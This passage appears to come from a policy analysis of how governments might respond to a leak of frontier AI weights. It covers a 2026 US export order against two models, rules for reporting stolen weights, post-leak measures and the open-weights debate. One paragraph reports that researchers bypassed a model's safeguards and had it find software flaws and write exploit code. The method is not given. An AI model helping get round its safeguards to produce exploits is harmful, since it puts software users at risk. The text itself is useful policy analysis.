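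Earlier attempts to control information after publication went badly. In 1979 the American government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later when a newspaper published similar information. In 1991 the encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release, although exporting it required a licence. Prosecutors investigated its author, Phil Zimmermann, for three years but brought no charges.

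A leak could also have weakened the 2025 rule for models that had not leaked. If the leaked model counted as open-weight, the rule would no longer have restricted exports of any less powerful closed model. General scores can be a poor guide to cyberattack skill, as with Kimi K3, so a rival's model with lower general scores than the leaked model could have become free to export even if it was better at cyberattack.

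### How Washington switched off two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

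The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the finding is correct, the government stopped a model worldwide over a capability already available in a model that people could download for free.

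Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. For the first time, Commerce used these powers to cover every foreign national, including those Anthropic employs in the United States.

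The order also treated using a model as a kind of export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. Harvard Law Review also draws a comparison with compiled programs, which computers can run but people cannot easily read. Giving one to a foreigner inside the United States does not legally count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Commerce might argue that rivals can distil a model from its answers, but distillation is a similarly indirect way to get the underlying technology.

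Within a week, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the required process in issuing the order and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the legal question remained open.

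On 26 June Commerce allowed a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that the bureau had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong users. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government early access to future models, rapid warnings about failed safeguards, and computing power for testing.

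The government also gained some influence over OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

None of this would have worked against a leaked copy of Fable 5, because no company could have switched it off. A similar order after a leak might have helped attackers, because lawful users would have lost the model while everyone else kept it. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone a model's weights is probably an export. Commerce therefore has a better legal case for controlling weights than for controlling access, even though it can stop access in a day and cannot recall leaked weights.

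RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that the order also showed allies that Washington could cut them off overnight, and that it may push other countries towards their own models or open-weight ones. After a leak, a government with that experience would have less reason to help the United States suppress the model, and might want to keep a copy.

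### Who has to be told about stolen weights

Reporting duties matter more for a theft than for a public leak, which governments would hear about from the news. If a company reports a theft before the thief publishes the weights, officials and software makers have some time to prepare. Three sets of rules deal with such reports:

| Rules | What a company has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration (unauthorised copying) of weights | 5 days after learning of it |
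| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Unauthorised access to weights, or exfiltration of them, that results in death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |

California's condition about death or injury leaves a large gap, because a company that discovered a theft of its weights would not have to report it under this part of the definition until someone had been hurt. Even then, the company might not know that the attacker had used its model. This helps explain why Anthropic has proposed that copying the weights be enough to require a report. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

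The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader definition, which listed theft, accidental release and "escape" of weights, as long as the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, but the original wording would suit a leak much better because it covers accidents as well as theft and does not require anyone to have been harmed.

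The European code is the strictest of the three about weights, but signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. The EU's AI Act, which underlies the code, requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents whether or not they have signed. RUSI notes that the Act also lets the EU's AI Office demand documents and test models itself. Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, a rule that suits leaks poorly because they can't be undone.

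The code also has an exemption like the one in the American export rule. Signatories do not have to apply its security measures to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are publicly available. The leak of a leading model could therefore free other developers from some of their duties to protect their own models.

Commey's model of defender head starts shows roughly how much reporting deadlines matter. Suppose a thief publishes stolen weights 30 days after the company discovers the theft, and defenders get access to the model as soon as the company reports it. At Commey's baseline values, defenders have about an 18% chance of having protection in place in time if the company reports immediately. The chance falls to 15% if the company reports after five days and 10% if it reports after 15. Faster reporting helps, but a month is too short for most defenders even when the report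 is immediate.

The reports go to officials, who would have to decide whether to warn hospitals and software companies. If they warned too many people, the thief could learn that the company had noticed the theft, and might publish the weights immediately.

### What governments could still do

Several measures would remain after the weights became public:

| Measure | Who could carry it out | Where it fails |
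|---|---|---|
| Removing copies | Hosting sites, usually at the developer's or a government's request | Torrents, foreign sites and altered copies |
| Refusing to run the model | Cloud companies and regulators | Small rentals and privately owned chips |
| Faster patching | Software makers, cyber agencies and every organisation that uses the software | Old equipment, short-staffed organisations and flaws nobody has found yet |
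| Screening dangerous materials | DNA companies, laboratory suppliers and health regulators | Suppliers that do not screen, and disguised or divided orders |
| Agreements between states | Mainly the United States and China | Secret use, and groups that neither government controls |

Large hosting sites would probably remove a leaked frontier model voluntarily, as they already do after copyright complaints. Forcing an unwilling site to remove it would be harder in the United States. Harvard Law Review notes that the main sanctions law bars the president from restricting "informational materials", and a court might decide that the term covers weights. Commercial hosts abroad need chips, so they would be easier to pressure than a file-sharing network. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to put companies that distil American models on a trade blacklist, according to SecureWorld's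 *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026). The same threat could discourage companies that depend on American hardware from selling access to a leaked model.

Cloud companies know who rents their chips and how many, but they often cannot tell which model a customer is running. Inspecting a customer's machine would break promises of confidentiality, and a customer could disguise the model by fine-tuning it. The November rule on remote computing avoids this problem because it is based on where the customer is headquartered. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers a data centre that starts serving Chinese companies long after buying its chips. Regulators could use a similar approach to limit very large deployments of a leaked model, such as 100,000 agents working on AI research, but it would miss a gang renting one server.

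The quickest way to strengthen cyber defence would be to give more defenders access to the developer's hosted version of the model. In June the US Commerce Department took two weeks to approve the first organisations for renewed access to Mythos 5. A government could draw up a list of approved organisations before a leak and include hospitals and water companies. The US cybersecurity agency CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install patches by a deadline, but it cannot order private hospitals to do so.

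Screening DNA orders has an advantage over the other measures because it does not depend on controlling the model, but it needs to be much better. In a test that MIT researchers ran with the FBI's approval, 36 of 38 DNA companies shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in response to disguised orders. Buyers can also place a dangerous order with whichever company checks least, so rules in one country help only partly.

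Existing international export agreements would help little after a leak. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main agreement on technology with both civilian and military uses, exempts software in the public domain, and China is not a member. The United States and China could more realistically cooperate on the consequences of a leak. Both would want to keep the model away from terrorists, and a direct line between their cyber agencies could help them establish that a criminal, not the other government, was behind an attack. Neither could check whether the other was running the leaked weights in its own data centres, so neither could put much trust in a promise not to use them.

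### The open-weights dispute of 2026

A public argument in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of the politics that would follow a leak. On 24 July more than 25 American companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI signed two days later, and the list eventually passed 100 signatories. The timing was awkward for them because that week the White House accused Moonshot, which was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3, of training the model on Anthropic's Fable.

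According to SecureWorld, the signatories argued that start-ups, hospitals and universities cannot afford to train their own models, and that open weights let them adapt one and keep control of their data. They said competition among many developers should also keep prices down. They also argued that closed models can fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas many people can examine an open one. They accepted that secret, large-scale distillation was a legitimate concern but wanted narrow legal remedies for it.

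Some of them, such as Nvidia and Microsoft, also profit when people run open models. But the June shutdown had given ordinary customers a reason to agree, because a business with a downloaded model would have kept working when Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 without notice.

Anthropic was the most notable company that did not sign. It said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, calls that statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Read literally, Anthropic's position would then rule out publishing the best ones. It would also favour Anthropic commercially, since it sells access to closed models.

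Alexander found nobody openly leading a campaign for a ban. Some officials wanted restrictions because the best open models were Chinese, but had not asked for a complete ban. Most AI safety organisations stayed neutral. The companies have still kept lobbying. Dille (2026) reported on 2 December in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance was asking lawmakers to protect access.

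### Would visible harm bring a ban?

Alexander expects the government to ban open-weight models eventually, but only after they have caused visible harm, because the public resists even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster and then demands drastic action once one begins. In this scenario, hacking with open models would first cause billions of dollars in damage, and the government would act long before the internet became unusable. Alexander therefore thinks safety advocates should save their political influence for the danger of AI takeover, which might come without warning.

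A similar argument applies to biological attacks. Most of those by non-state actors have killed nobody. AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, and an AI-assisted attack that killed two people would be enough to prompt a ban.

Alexander admits that the warning might not come. Attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that AI could go from the twofold to the thousandfold stage before anyone tries one. He replies that AI would probably make attempts more common as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get the public's attention. By a rough calculation, going from two to a thousand takes about nine doublings, or 32 months if each takes 3.6 months, like the doublings in METR's measure of task length. The chance of no warning in that time would be about 7% if there were one noticeable attempt a year on average, and 58% if there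 were one every five years. Nobody knows whether AI's usefulness for biological attacks grows at anything like this rate.

A leak strengthens the objection. If it brought public capability forward by seven months, the interval would shrink to 25 months, and the two chances of no warning would rise to 12% and 66%. Alexander also relies on closed models being about six months ahead, and a leak of the best model would remove that lead.

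A ban would also come too late to stop the release that prompted it. An American ban wouldn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, although it could keep American companies from using their models. As SecureWorld points out, defenders would lose useful tools, while Chinese developers could keep publishing.

The events of 2017 are some evidence against the prediction. WannaCry and NotPetya did billions of dollars in damage, and the press widely reported their connection to the NSA. Congress did not pass a bill that would have written into law how the government decides which software flaws to keep secret. The White House published its internal policy on those decisions that November, and American agencies continued to collect flaws. Large, visible harm did not lead to a ban in that case, though governments may be quicker to restrict companies than their own spies.

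The June order supports Alexander's view that officials can act quickly. They acted within three days of a release, on thin evidence and before anyone had reported harm. But they targeted the one company they could easily reach and left alone an open-weight model with the same reported capability. After a leak, lawmakers might make a similar mistake by banning planned open-weight releases, since the companies behind them are known and mostly obey the law. Such a ban would not prevent another leak from a closed developer. Preventing one would require closed developers to improve their security.
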